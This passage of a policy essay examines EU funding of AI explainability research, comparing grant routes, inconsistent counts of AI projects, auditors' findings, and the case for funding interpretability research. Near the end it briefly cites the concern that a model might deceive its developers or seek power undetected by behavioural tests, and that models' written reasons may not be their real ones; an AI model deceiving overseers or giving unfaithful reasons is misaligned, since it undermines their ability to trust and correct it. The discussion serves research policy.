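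The two routes differ in too many ways for the comparison to separate these accounts. ERC grantees need no industrial partners, readiness level or pathway to impact, and any of these differences could explain the gap even if the seven requirements had no effect. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie networks would be a better control for the consortium rules, because they also bring several organisations together but let applicants choose the subject. The European Research Executive Agency's *Why AI matters* counts more than 1,200 AI-related projects since 2014, with total funding of over €1.7 billion, and about three-quarters of the projects came through the Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme. Not all of these are networks, and most presumably have nothing to do with explanation, so someone would have to read the summaries to find the relevant ones. NL4XAI, which covered users and the law, is only one case.

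Researchers funded by the European Research Council (ERC) are also exposed to EU policy, and applicants can read the ERC's announcements that its grants help to carry out the EU's rules. The comparison can detect only the effect of the calls, so it would show no difference if the law had influenced both groups equally, however strongly.

Researchers also choose where to send each idea. Many apply to both programmes, and it makes sense for them to send an idea about a network's units to the ERC and an idea about a hospital's decision system to a consortium. The two sets of grants would then look quite different even if nobody had changed their research. In that case the calls would not affect the total amount of reverse engineering, provided that the ERC had enough money for the good proposals. It probably did not, since it rejects most applications for Starting Grants.

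The change in EU policy may soon provide another test. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) describes a move in the EU's language from ethics, fundamental rights and transparency to simpler rules, competitiveness and sovereignty. In 2018 the EU's target for public and private investment in AI was €20 billion a year. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it aimed to mobilise €200 billion, much of it for industry and computing. If trustworthy-AI requirements kept consortia away from reverse engineering, that work's share of the research should grow as those requirements fade from the calls. If the readiness levels and industrial partners kept them away, consortia will drop explanations for users without taking up reverse engineering.

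### What nobody has counted

A count of funded projects by type of explanation would be better evidence than these arguments. None of the main published analyses of the EU's AI portfolio includes one, and even their totals for AI projects differ.

Science|Business collected its figures from CORDIS by hand. As of 7 March 2024, it found 297 AI projects in Horizon Europe, 59 of them approved in the first two months of 2024, and 489 in the whole of Horizon 2020. It identified the projects by their subject labels. CORDIS assigns these labels semi-automatically, using language-processing software, so the counts depend on how that process classified each project.

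Brandizzi searched the titles and objectives of 13,674 Horizon Europe projects for a long list of words and counted 2,065 as AI projects, seven times as many as Science|Business had found. Part of the gap may come from the dates of the two datasets, but the list also includes "robot", "big data", "data analysis" and "supercomputer", so an astronomy project that plans to analyse a lot of data could be counted as AI research.

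The totals in euros vary just as much. Eticas put EU investment in AI from 2014 to 2020 at €10 billion, or 13.4% of the available funding, according to The Living Library's *How public money is shaping the future of AI*. The Commission had planned to spend €2.5 billion on AI research over the same seven years. Some of the difference must come from what each counted as AI, since the Commission is unlikely to have spent four times what it planned.

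A keyword search for explainability would be worse. Searching titles for "explainable" would find EXTRA-BRAIN, which is mostly about efficient networks, but miss Giannotti's project, whose title has "explanation", and Control-LM, whose title has "interpreting". Adding those words would bring in projects by historians who interpret manuscripts. Even a perfect list of keywords would not separate user-facing explanation from reverse engineering, because researchers in both fields use "interpretability" and "transparency". For a reliable count, at least two people would need to read each project summary, classify it independently and compare their answers. For projects like RobustifAI, the summary would not be enough.

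The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had no accurate overview of its AI projects because it had not systematically tagged them in the EU's 2014–2020 programmes. The Commission introduced a tagging system only for Horizon Europe. To identify the AI grants, the auditors had to search project titles for terms such as "machine learning", which would miss a project like XMANAI if its title used only other words. They found €1.4 billion in grants this way for 2018 to 2020, close to the target of €1.5 billion. In 2021 and 2022, spending was €0.6 billion below target, mainly because the EU adopted Horizon Europe late.

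The Commission also had no performance targets for its AI grants and collected no data on Horizon 2020 projects after they ended. Nobody coordinated the work across the departments and agencies involved. The EU paid for three separate, unconnected classifications of AI, including one by VISION, the project that coordinated TAILOR and its sister networks. The auditors recommended introducing measurable targets and consistent tagging across all EU spending by the end of 2025. In June 2026, Warso and Keseru reported that the EU still had no consistent method for tagging its AI spending.

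The auditors examined value for money and did not ask whether trustworthy-AI conditions had changed the research. But their findings mean that the Commission could not have answered that question, because it asked for trustworthy AI for years without keeping records that would show whether the request made a difference. This slightly weakens the claim that the EU steered the research, since officials who want to steer research usually check whether it is changing as they intended.

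### Which explanations public money should buy

Whether the EU was right to support user-facing explanation is a separate question from why it did so. The best argument in favour is that people have legal rights to reasons for decisions about them. The Court of Justice has confirmed one such right under the GDPR, and the AI Act contains another. Many of the systems that make these decisions are small models with a few dozen inputs, so an applicant who is refused a loan needs a true reason in plain words and does not need anyone to reverse-engineer a chatbot. The studies in Pisa showed how hard it is to provide such a reason even when the model is simple.

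Public money should go where private money does not, and on this view the EU chose well. AI companies have their own reasons to study how their models work internally, and they employ many of the best people in the field, but they have little reason to help a customer they have refused build a case against them. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, gave CK nothing useful for years after a court had ruled in her favour.

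Critics of reverse engineering would add that it may never work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in the United States, and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. They said nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to understand, and that years of work had produced few practical results. The *MIB* benchmark gives them some support, since none of the methods it tested convincingly found the carried 1 in a simple sum.

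Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument supports the EU's emphasis less than it seems to. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's activations than trace its individual parts, but both approaches require looking inside the model. Their argument therefore doesn't support surrogates such as LORE, which ignore the activations.

On the other side, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people cannot safely rely on very capable AI without knowing how it works. He worried mainly that a model might deceive its developers, or seek power, in ways that tests of its behaviour would miss. He wanted something like a brain scan for models that could reliably find most such problems by 2027. Amodei's company sells AI models, so he has an interest in how governments see their risks. But his argument holds regardless, because an explanation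 based only on a model's answers in tests is a poor guide to what the model will do outside them.

The two sides are partly discussing different systems. A bank's random forest will not deceive anyone, and failing to give customers reasons is a small part of what could go wrong with a system that runs a company's software. Explaining decisions to users becomes difficult when a company uses a language model to make decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants, because the explanation depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. The model can write fluent reasons for ranking a candidate ninth, but they may not be the real ones, as with the chains of thought that Tutek and colleagues tested. Honouring the legal right in these cases requires research on model internals, so a funder that cares about the right should want both that research and work on user-facing explanations.

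Companies pay for reverse engineering of their own models and decide what to publish, which also weakens the claim that they will fund this work. A regulator who doubts a company's account of its model needs experts who do not work for that company and have not signed its non-disclosure agreements. Universities are the obvious place to train them.

The case against the EU is mainly that it kept spending too large a share of its explainability money on explanations for users. That emphasis was reasonable in 2019, when the models in question were mostly small and methods for large ones barely existed, but less so in 2024, when the Commission had itself recognised how badly existing explainability methods coped with generative AI. Correcting this would have taken only the €7.5 million planned for one consortium, which was enough for four or five grants the size of the ERC's average Starting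 Grant. The Commission could have reserved that sum for small teams, starting from readiness level 1, and judged them on whether their accounts of a model correctly predicted what happened when someone changed its parts. Half of the topic's original €15 million would have remained for robustness or for explanations to users.
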